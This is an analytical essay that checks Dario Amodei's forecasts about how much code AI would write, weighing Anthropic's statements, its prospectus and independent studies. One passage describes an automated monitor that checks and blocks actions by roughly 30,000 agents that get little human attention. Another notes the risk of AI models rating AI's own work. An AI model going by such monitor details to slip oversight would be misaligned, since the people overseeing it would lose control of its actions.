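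Greenblatt was harsher about the interview. He accepts that a careful reader of the whole exchange with Benioff could get roughly the right idea, because Amodei did retreat to "many teams". But Amodei never clearly corrected his first statement, and Greenblatt thinks journalists were quite reasonable to report it. He concludes that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even on a question this simple, unless something more official and precise supports them. He thinks this applies especially when Amodei has an incentive to mislead, as he did here, both to show that his forecast had come true and to suggest that AI was progressing quickly.

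The failure to admit the error worried Greenblatt more than the overconfident forecast did. Part of Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends on the public trusting what the company says about how capable and dangerous AI is. He also alleges a wider pattern in which Anthropic's leaders leave convenient misconceptions uncorrected, most often among employees. His examples are the beliefs that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities and that its safety policy would stop it from imposing large risks. He offers no evidence for this allegation in the article, so it should carry less weight than his point about the interview, which anyone can check against Amodei's words.

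He also credited Amodei with making a forecast that people could check. He worried that his criticism might teach chief executives to avoid specifics, and promised to go out of his way to praise those who make meaningful short-term predictions. He would like Anthropic to make more predictions for the next 3 to 12 months, with clear criteria for success. They could cover, for example, which software tasks AI will be able to complete alone. If the company considers the share of code written by AI important, he wants it to publish the number in something like a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, and to explain exactly what it measured.

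On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026, Amodei stood by his position. Anthropic later published official figures, which partly met Greenblatt's request and are better evidence than the podcast of whether Amodei or Greenblatt was right.

### Cherny and the spokesperson in January 2026

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. He was replying to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, "each one 100% written by Claude", according to Nolan's Fortune article *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026).

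Cherny's claim about his own code is unusually clear. He said that he didn't make even small edits by hand, so there is no question of how to count code written partly by him and partly by AI, and the result is the same whether one counts lines, commits or characters. But the claim covers only one person, who was probably among the first to work this way.

Cherny also said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the share was between 70 and 90 percent company-wide and about 90 percent for Claude Code's own code. Neither is reported to have explained how they got their figures. The lower company-wide figure deserves more trust, because I expect the spokesperson checked it with someone, whereas Cherny was writing a social media post.

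Amodei had given the same range as the spokesperson four months earlier, in September. If it was accurate both times, the share hardly changed while Cherny, by his own account, stopped writing code altogether. It seems more likely that the share rose and that Amodei's range was too high. Greenblatt's estimate fits this better, since a rise from around 50 percent in October to at least 70 percent in January is fast but believable when people are switching to agents.

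### The company article of June 2026

*When AI builds itself* was the first publication to give a company-wide figure and also state which code it covered and some of its faults. It reported that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, which is close to the measure Greenblatt had asked for. The true share was probably higher, because the company's records had gaps.

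Press reports simplified the claim. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) dropped the word "over" and referred to "production code" instead of merged code. Production code is a narrower category, because code can be merged into a shared code base without ever running in a product that customers use.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The company itself warned that counting lines almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, which people could miss if they treat more code as more progress. The State of Brand, a marketing publication, acknowledges this warning in an otherwise critical piece.

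Merging may now be weaker evidence that a person decided to keep the code. By June 2026, an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes at Anthropic before they could merge, according to a passage of the article reposted on skybrian-links. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Claude was therefore doing part of the checking as well as most of the writing. Many staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code had still been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about equal. The code still counts toward the forecast, which set no standard of quality, but a merged line in 2026 may have had less human attention than one in 2024.

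### The prospectus figure for September 2026

Anthropic publicly filed its share prospectus, part of the Form S-1, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports the company's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Tahiti Infos (2026) reported the claim in the same terms a week after the company's shares began trading.

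Anthropic doesn't define "contribution", according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). It could mean a line, a single modification or a whole set of changes. The company also doesn't specify how much of Claude's code reached production without a person altering it. It cautions that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has independently verified them.

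The unit could matter a great deal. Anthropic's customer dashboard counts a pull request toward AI's share if it contains at least one AI-written line, and a figure above 90 percent would show little under that rule. However, the company claimed that Claude *wrote* the contributions, which would be misleading for a pull request with only one AI line. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the same verb from the amended filing. The figure therefore more naturally refers to lines or commits.

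The prospectus includes another figure that allows a rough check. Anthropic reported that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all by hand, 45 times that would be 4,500. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of those, 450 lines a day would come from elsewhere, four and a half times what the engineer used to write. That is hard to believe, because engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, according to the same filing. If the engineer still wrote 100 lines a day, Claude's share would be about 98 percent.

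So if the volume figure is right and both figures count lines, "more than 90 percent" is probably a cautious description of a higher share. The remainder may be largely generated files and AI code not credited to Claude in the records. The same calculation for the June article, with eight times the old volume and the same 100 lines written by hand, gives an AI share of 87.5 percent, which is consistent with "over 80". These are only plausibility checks, because all the inputs come from Anthropic and the older averages may include some AI-written code.

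Some reports greatly overstated the September claim. Basu, in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic*, wrote that Claude "contributed 90% of the company's codebase". Anthropic had described only the code added in one month, whereas a codebase also includes older code that people wrote and nobody has replaced. Readers may also confuse the figure with another in a report Anthropic published in September, where it said that Claude collaborates on 90 percent of staff work. In the same report, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" only 26 percent of AI research and development, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

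| Month described | AI share | Who gave the figure | Code covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research | Code written at Anthropic | None given |
| October 2025 | 90%, "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Amodei, to Benioff | All code at Anthropic, then many teams | None given |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Merged lines, company-wide | Estimate, largely from private discussions |
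| January 2026 | 100% | Cherny, quoted by Nolan | His own code | His own account |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny, quoted by Nolan | The rest of the company's code | None given |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Spokesperson, to Nolan | Company-wide | None given |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic, in its June article | Merged code | Internal records with known gaps |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's prospectus, reported by Business Standard | Contributions to the codebase | Internal records, "contribution" undefined |

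### How much weight each source deserves

Interview remarks deserve the least trust. Amodei was speaking without notes about a forecast on which his reputation partly depended, and nobody had to approve his words first. When Benioff asked a follow-up question, Amodei narrowed the claim from all of Anthropic to many of its teams. Interviews can still be informative when a speaker says something against his own interest, as Amodei did with the "70" in his September range.

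The June article is better evidence because several people presumably worked on it, it specifies that it counts merged code, and it includes caveats that make Anthropic's results look less impressive. But Anthropic still chose which numbers to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the calculation.

In the United States, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, may also ask a company to substantiate its business claims during their review. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June 2026. That draft can't have included the September number, so the staff had less than four weeks to question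 it before the public filing. It is not known whether they did. The prospectus cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

Legal liability discourages false statements much more than vague ones. A lawyer worried about being sued will prefer "more than 90 percent" to an exact figure, and may be content to leave "contribution" undefined, since a claim that fits several definitions is harder to prove wrong. The prospectus is also meant to sell shares in a company that sells a coding agent. Infobae cites the trade publication AI News Today, which pointed out that the figure doubles as an advertisement for Claude Code. I think the figure is very likely true on some sensible definition, but that we can't tell which one.

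The more formal sources also cast doubt on the informal ones. If Claude had been writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code in October 2025, its share would have had to fall to explain the spokesperson's figure of 70 to 90 percent in January and the company's figure of only "over 80" for May. That is implausible, because the models were improving and staff were using them more. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026.

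### How late the forecast was at Anthropic

September 2026 is the first month for which Anthropic has officially reported a company-wide share above 90 percent. That was 18 months after Amodei made his forecast and a year after the longest interval he gave had ended.

The share may have passed 90 percent before then, since Anthropic gave a figure for September without saying when the share reached that level. If the May figure is taken at face value, the share passed 90 percent between June and September 2026, because a company that had already reached 90 percent would hardly have advertised "over 80". The forecast would then have come true at Anthropic 9 to 12 months late, at or just after the end of the range Greenblatt had predicted.

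An earlier date is possible if the records missed enough of Claude's work. If the true share were 90 percent, the records would only have to miss one in nine of Claude's lines for the measured share to be 80 percent. Someone who trusts the top of the spokesperson's range could put the crossing around January 2026, between four and five months late. Putting it inside the window would mean setting aside Greenblatt's estimate, the low end of Amodei's own range and the spokesperson's figure from four months later. The broader measure, which includes scripts that ran once, gives Amodei a better chance of being right, but the only estimate of it is Greenblatt's "closer to 90% than 50%", which could easily mean 75 or 80 percent.

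The second date, 10 March 2026, falls between the spokesperson's figure for January and the company's figure for May. Neither figure supports the idea that AI was writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by then, although Amodei had only said that it might. If the rough calculation from the volume of code is right, and Claude's share was around 98 percent by the summer of 2026, the company may have reached that level about half a year after that date.

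## Checking code written elsewhere and scoring the forecast

Amodei's words best fit a forecast about the code that programmers write at any employer. Nobody counts all of that code, most of which sits in private company repositories. Researchers can measure AI's share of public code, and some large companies report the share for their own. None of these figures had come near 90 percent by 10 September 2025, but several are poor measures, and the true share may have been well above them.

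### Before the forecast

The most careful estimate uses data that ends ten weeks before Amodei spoke. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (blocks of code that each do one job) in Python, a widely used programming language. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable models existed. To get matching AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. They then ran the classifier on 5 million functions by about 160,000 developers in six countries.

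At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of the functions that American developers contributed, compared with 23 or 24 percent in Germany and France and 20 percent in India. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) had earlier put the American share at 30.1 percent and China's at 11.7 percent, using a somewhat different sample.

Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, the classifier scores the AI-written one higher about 96 percent of the time, though it was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models. The sample covers only open-source Python, and Python makes up roughly 17 percent of the code on GitHub. The researchers point out that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed similar shares of AI-written code at their own companies, which is some reason to think the result holds more widely.

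In the leading country, the AI share had taken about four years to rise from zero to 29 percent. For the forecast to come true on the general reading, the share would have had to triple in a little over eight months, and do so worldwide.

### Traces of coding agents

The public evidence about the deadline itself consists mainly of traces that coding agents leave behind. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed such traces in mid-October 2025, a month after the window closed. Agents had helped with most of the commits in some of those projects and only a handful in others.

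The share of commits that openly declared AI involvement, for instance with a co-author tag, was much smaller. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the software packages that other programs depend on most. In these repositories, the share rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent by July 2026. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked for fewer kinds of declaration in about 24,000 commits to 15 critical projects, and found them in less than 1 percent during the first half of 2026.

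These are minimum figures, and the true ones could be many times higher. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories with several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many adoption studies do, would have found 3.3 percent of them. Some tools left no mark on commits. Cursor had configuration files in 28,909 projects by December 2024, but the researchers could not attribute a single commit to it. They also don't know how many commits their combined methods missed.

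Still, the undercount would have to be enormous for the forecast to have been right. Multiplying the 0.48 percent for August 2025 by thirty gives only about 14 percent, and thirty is too high a multiplier for a count that already includes co-author tags. For AI to have made 90 percent of those commits, more than 99 percent of its work would have had to go undeclared. Maintainers of critical software are probably more cautious than most programmers, so the share elsewhere was likely higher. But Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* shows a similar pattern across the site, with the share of pull requests opened by AI accounts near zero in the first half of 2025 and reaching about 10 percent late in the year.

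Marks of AI use in public code became far more common in 2026. In February, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4 percent and forecast that it would pass 20 percent by the end of the year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that, by the second quarter, there was traceable AI use in 17 percent of pull requests in public projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. Programmers on those projects are probably more likely than most to use AI tools.

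The latest figure is from the end of November 2026, when 17.8 percent of 1,990 recent public pull requests carried an agent's mark, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). This is a rough number from a commercial site whose text and tables don't always agree. According to the text, weekly pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent have halved since December, but the table next to it shows a 99 percent fall in four weeks.

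Raw totals can mislead even when accurate. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) draws on 7.79 million commits, made over 13 months, that name Claude as co-author. That is a large amount of code, but calculating AI's share would also require the number of commits that people made in the same period.

### What other companies reported

Google is the most useful comparison, because it also develops leading AI models and has given a figure several times. It put the AI share of its new code at more than 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. Google reports these figures itself, so they are open to the same doubts as Anthropic's. But Google has an incentive to make its AI look useful, yet it claimed that AI wrote only half of its new code around the time when Amodei's forecast implied 90 percent of all code. Bodkin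 and colleagues list OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies that by 2026 reported a share of 75 percent or more.

Microsoft's figure is less precise. In April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories was "probably all written by software". ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* rounds this up to "around 30%". Nadella also seems to have meant all the code in the repositories, whereas the forecast concerned only new code.

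Figures that cover many employers are harder to find. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers by ShiftMag, a publication for software developers. The analysis put the AI share of production code at 26.9 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 22 percent the quarter before. The 22 percent figure is the closest in time to the September deadline, but it is second-hand and should carry less weight than the published studies. Developer surveys give higher numbers, such as 42 percent in one by the software company Sonar. Lenz argues that such surveys count code that AI helped with as code that AI wrote.

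In October 2025 Amodei told Benioff that the forecast had come true at a number of companies Anthropic worked with, but he didn't name them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this could happen at a company with favorable conditions. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

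The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026, seven months after the implied window ended. The steepest rise followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The researchers did not control how the company applied the label, and a pull request labelled as AI-made may contain lines written by people. But if a company this well placed reached the forecast level seven months late, programmers in general are very unlikely to have reached it on time.

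### What happened to output

Amodei had also expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as parts of the job were left to them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests the average active developer submitted each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

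Some of that increase would have happened anyway. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 46 percent increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, which is reasonable, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

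The additional code also doubled each reviewer's load, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The company didn't reverse merged changes more often than before, which is mildly reassuring about quality. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain on reviewers in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' output of code rose by a median of 183 percent, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half.

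AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote much more than the amount of software they finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

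| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think people slow the later stages, because someone still has to review changes and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean the two only work in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means additional AI code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. In four app stores, they found more new apps but no increase in total use. The study leaves out most private company software, and developers chose whether to adopt the tools.

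The figure for lines is more favourable to Amodei than anything else in the public data. If these developers wrote as many lines by hand as before, AI was writing 16.3 of every 17.3 lines, or 94 percent. Suppose that a fraction f of all developers worked like this, that the rest used no AI, and that everyone wrote the same amount by hand. The AI share of all lines would then be

share = 16.3f/(1 + 16.3f)

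This share reaches 90 percent when f is about 0.55. A generous guess at f for October 2025 is 0.19, which treats every GitHub project with any trace of an agent as the work of a full adopter. That gives a share of 76 percent, still short of the forecast. The real figure was probably much lower, because many of those projects contained only a few agent commits. But the calculation shows how a minority of heavy users could push the share of lines far above the share of commits.

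### The verdicts at six and twelve months

The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge the forecast in early September 2025, a few days before six months had passed. Claude gave Anthropic's chief executive an F and called the forecast "wildly off the mark". It estimated that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. Claude based these figures on other people's estimates in industry surveys, not on new measurements.

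The reporters also spoke to Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of an AI start-up, who said he would not be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was significantly lower for backend code, which runs behind it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that programmers disagreed so strongly about whether the forecast had come true because they do different work.

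ITPro reached the same conclusion in its headline after the six months had passed. The verdict is right on the general reading, but the evidence is weak. The Google and Microsoft figures dated from before the six months began. Much of the rest concerned whether developers trust AI code, and programmers can merge code they distrust. The article also cites a finding by the software company Cloudsmith that around 42 percent of developers had codebases full of AI code, but this measures the share of developers rather than the share of code.

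Daring Fireball judged the forecast more favorably on 13 March 2026. Its author had saved the quotation a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it, and now wrote that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be generating at least 90 percent of new lines of code. The author thought much of that code was for software that nobody would have written without AI.

The point about additional software agrees with Demirer and colleagues' findings, but the 90 percent figure was a guess. Under the formula above, it could be correct only if more than half of all developers had become heavy users of agents by March 2026, the date the guess referred to. Even if it was correct, that date was six months after the deadline for 90 percent.

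### Scoring the 90 percent forecast

Any numerical score depends on the probability that a reader attributes to Amodei's forecast. If that probability was 65 percent, as Redwood Research estimated, he gave a 35 percent chance to what happened.

The logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and each halving of that probability lowers the score by one bit. Amodei gave the actual outcome a 35 percent chance, so he scores log₂(0.35), or −1.51 bits. A sceptic who gave the forecast a 20 percent chance of coming true, and so an 80 percent chance of failing, scores log₂(0.80), or −0.32. A forecaster with no view either way, who gave it 50 percent, would have scored −1, somewhat better than Amodei. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Amodei gets 0.42 and the sceptic 0.04.

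The sceptic's lead of 1.19 bits means the failure was about 2.3 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on Amodei's. A reader who had trusted the two equally in March 2025 should now favour the sceptic by about 70 to 30. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses 35 percent of predictions made with 65 percent confidence, so one miss can't show that Amodei's judgement is poor.

The score depends heavily on the assumed confidence. If Amodei was 90 percent confident, as his words also allow, he scores log₂(0.10), or −3.32 bits, a penalty more than twice as large. The score is the same whether he meant Anthropic's code or code in general, because the forecast failed on both readings and the log score doesn't measure the size of a miss. Redwood Research is still right that the forecast looks substantially worse if he meant code in general. AI was writing around 50 percent of Anthropic's code,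 more than half of the predicted 90 percent, while the share in the rest of the industry was probably much lower.

Amodei's forecast looks worse if we score how long the event took, and not just whether it met the six-month deadline. Suppose he thought the event had the same chance of happening in each month until it came, with even odds of seeing it within 4.5 months. That gives it a 60 percent chance of happening within six months, close to the 65 percent above, and only a 10 percent chance of taking more than 15 months. It probably took 15 to 18 months at Anthropic, and it has probably taken longer elsewhere.

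### Why "may" has no score

The claim about essentially all code can't be scored this way. If "may" meant a 5 percent chance, Amodei's penalty is −log₂(0.95), or only 0.07 bits. If it meant 60 percent, the penalty is 1.32 bits, almost as much as for the firmer claim. His words are compatible with both, so a score would mostly measure the reader's guess about what he meant. The event did not happen by March 2026, and a listener who heard "may" as "probably will" ended up with a less accurate belief than the one Amodei had strictly stated.

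Amodei made another prediction with a date that evening and hedged it the same way. Anthropic grades its models by AI safety level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels for dangerous germs. He described an ASL-3 model as one that could, for example, guide an unskilled person through work on biological weapons that would otherwise require something like a PhD in virology. According to the CFR transcript, he said Anthropic's models were at level two and approaching level three, and that "we may actually hit that this year".

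On 22 May 2025, ten weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold but hadn't established that it had. Amodei's remark was therefore roughly right. It deserves less credit than a public forecast about the whole industry, because Anthropic had its own test results and decides for itself when the safeguards apply. But it is evidence that not all of his near-term predictions that evening were too early.

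### Verdicts by reading and deadline

| Whose code | Deadline and claim | Closest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code that programmers write at work | 10 September 2025: 90 percent expected | 22 percent of production code in autumn 2025, cited by Lenz; 50 percent at Google | Wrong, probably by a wide margin |
| All code that programmers write at work | 10 March 2026: essentially all, as a possibility | 26.9 percent of production code that winter, cited by Lenz; 75 percent at Google in April | Did not happen; no score without a probability |
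| Merged code at Anthropic | 10 September 2025: 90 percent expected | About 50 percent in October, estimated by Redwood Research | Wrong; came true 9 to 12 months late on Anthropic's figures |
| Merged code at Anthropic | 10 March 2026: essentially all, as a possibility | 70 to 90 percent in January; over 80 percent in May | Probably did not happen; no score without a probability |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | 10 September 2025: 90 percent expected | "Closer to 90% than 50%" in October, estimated by Redwood Research | Uncertain, but more likely wrong than right |
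| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | 10 March 2026: essentially all, as a possibility | No published figure | Unknown |

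## Checking the later claim about whole software jobs

Amodei made a larger claim in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he spoke alongside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist. He said some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. At the time, an Anthropic spokesperson put the AI share of the company's code at between 70 and 90 percent. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) quotes Amodei's forecast, which began "I think… I don't know…" and went on, "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs (software engineers) do end to end".

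International Business Times UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* dates the remark to 20 January 2026, so the implied window runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. As of 4 December 2026, 47 days remain.

Amodei hedged this claim more heavily than the 90 percent forecast, for which he had said "I think we'll be there". Here he said "I don't know" and then "might", so he was describing only a possibility, and the claim can't be scored as wrong if the outcome doesn't happen. The claim also covers two quite different outcomes, AI doing more than half of the work ("most") and AI doing the whole job ("all").

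The published quotations differ in one word. Finviz's *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months* has "what we do end to end" instead of "what SWEs do". Engineers often pronounce "SWE" as a word, so a transcriber could mishear one for the other. If he said "we", the claim could be about Anthropic's engineers, whom he had just mentioned, rather than the whole profession. "SWEs" is more likely, because a transcriber would hardly turn a common word into jargon by accident, but both readings are worth checking.

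Some reports turned Amodei's claim about work into a claim about jobs. In a list of remarks heard at Davos, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that software engineers were "six to 12 months from being obsolete", and the International Business Times headline described the profession as disappearing. He said neither of these things in the passage they were reporting.

### From lines of code to whole jobs

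A few weeks later, Amodei explained how he saw the difference in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He regarded writing 90 percent of the lines as a weak criterion, and thought people had confused it with needing 90 percent fewer engineers. He described several harder criteria that fall between the two, about the tasks that make up the job, such as setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos.

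| Criterion | What is left for people | Amodei's dated claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90 percent of the lines | The other lines, and the rest of the job | Expected by 10 September 2025 |
| AI writes all the lines | Everything except writing code | "Essentially all" possible by 10 March 2026 |
| AI does 90 percent of the tasks | The last tenth, and supervision | "Most", a lower bar, possible by 20 January 2027 |
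| AI does all of today's tasks | New work at a higher level, such as managing agents | "Maybe all", possible by 20 January 2027 |
| Companies need 90 percent fewer engineers | Far fewer jobs | None in the Davos remark |

The steps differ greatly in how much they raise productivity. AI that writes all the code at most doubles the productivity of an engineer who spends half the week coding. AI that does 90 percent of the whole job without supervision makes that engineer ten times as productive. The last step also depends on demand for software, because a company whose engineers are ten times as productive still needs just as many of them if it wants ten times as much software.

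The distinction between writing code and doing a whole software job partly clarifies the 2025 forecast. Amodei had already said at CFR that programmers would still handle specification, design and security, so he didn't invent the distinction afterwards. But it only answers people who thought he had predicted mass redundancies. The better objection is that AI was not writing 90 percent of the lines by September 2025, and missing that criterion looks worse if it is called a weak one.

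The claim he made at Davos in January 2026 is a new forecast. In March 2025, the closest he came to dating the rest of the job was saying that AI would do basically any remote work in two to four years, which means March 2027 at the earliest. At Davos he suggested that AI might do all of software engineering before it does other remote work. If that happens, he deserves credit for the Davos forecast, but the verdict on the earlier coding forecast stays the same.

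### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Testing the Davos claim requires counting tasks, not lines of code. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, workers could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. For AI to do most of the work end to end by January 2027, that share would have to more than double in under a year and a half.

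In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people.

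At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what work was needed, build and test a solution, and deploy it. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AL3 and AL4 together made up more than 90 percent of the work, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic placed no measured area at AL5.

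AL4 is the closest match to "most" in the Davos claim, and AL5 is the closest match to "maybe all". On that comparison, one month into the window, AI was about halfway to leading most of the work and had not begun to do all of it.

The growth rate matters more than the August level, but two data points are too few to determine the curve. Technology adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, on which ln(s/(1−s)) rises by the same amount each month, where s is the share. If February was 1 percent, that quantity rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, or 0.59 a month. At that rate, the share would pass 50 percent in October 2026 and 90 percent around the end of January 2027. A straight line through the same two points doesn't reach 50 percent until February 2027, just after the window closes. Either is possible, so we can't yet tell from the index whether "most" will come true at Anthropic.

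The measure is also rough. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. A model that overrates what AI contributed would inflate the share, and a newer model might rate the same work differently. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. In October, Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic had borrowed, published an article subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" on whether AI can automate AI research and development.

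Anthropic's headline figure for the index combines research and engineering. Claude probably leads a larger share of the engineering, since code is easier to test than a research idea.

"Supervises" may also mean very little. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company had about 3,000 employees the previous December. Even if the staff has doubled since, people can't follow each agent step by step. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions it analysed that month. This suggests many AL4 tasks get little human attention between the prompt and the result. But someone still has to judge the result, and by June human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

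### Evidence from individual projects

The most impressive single project is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents rewrote it in another language, Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is about 48,700 lines a day. Reading them at one line a second would take thirteen and a half hours, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automated checks. One programmer writing 100 lines a day would need more than 20 years to write as much. AI's part in this went well beyond autocomplete or typing.

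However, a port is unusually well suited to AI. The old program shows exactly what the new one must do, and engineers can run the same tests on both and compare the results. People had already made most of the design decisions over several years, and somebody decided that the port was worth doing. In March 2025, Amodei had said that programmers would still do those parts of the job. So the port is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, precisely specified task, but weak evidence that they can decide what to build.

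Deciding what to build is harder to test because there is no earlier program to compare the result with. For example, a company's agents could do all the engineering for an open research question, but the researchers who posed the question might reject the result.

This imaginary project would be a complete success for AI if measured by lines of code. It would meet the second criterion in the table, even though the people who knew the problem best would not accept the outcome. Doing an engineer's job requires writing programs that do the right thing as well as run.

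METR (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary software projects. Its first trial found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In February it reported that returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was only 4 percent less. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most tend to drop out of such an experiment. The tools have also improved a lot since then. But if AI had been close to doing most of these developers' work around the time Amodei spoke, even a flawed trial should have found a much larger effect.

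### How fast Anthropic develops its models

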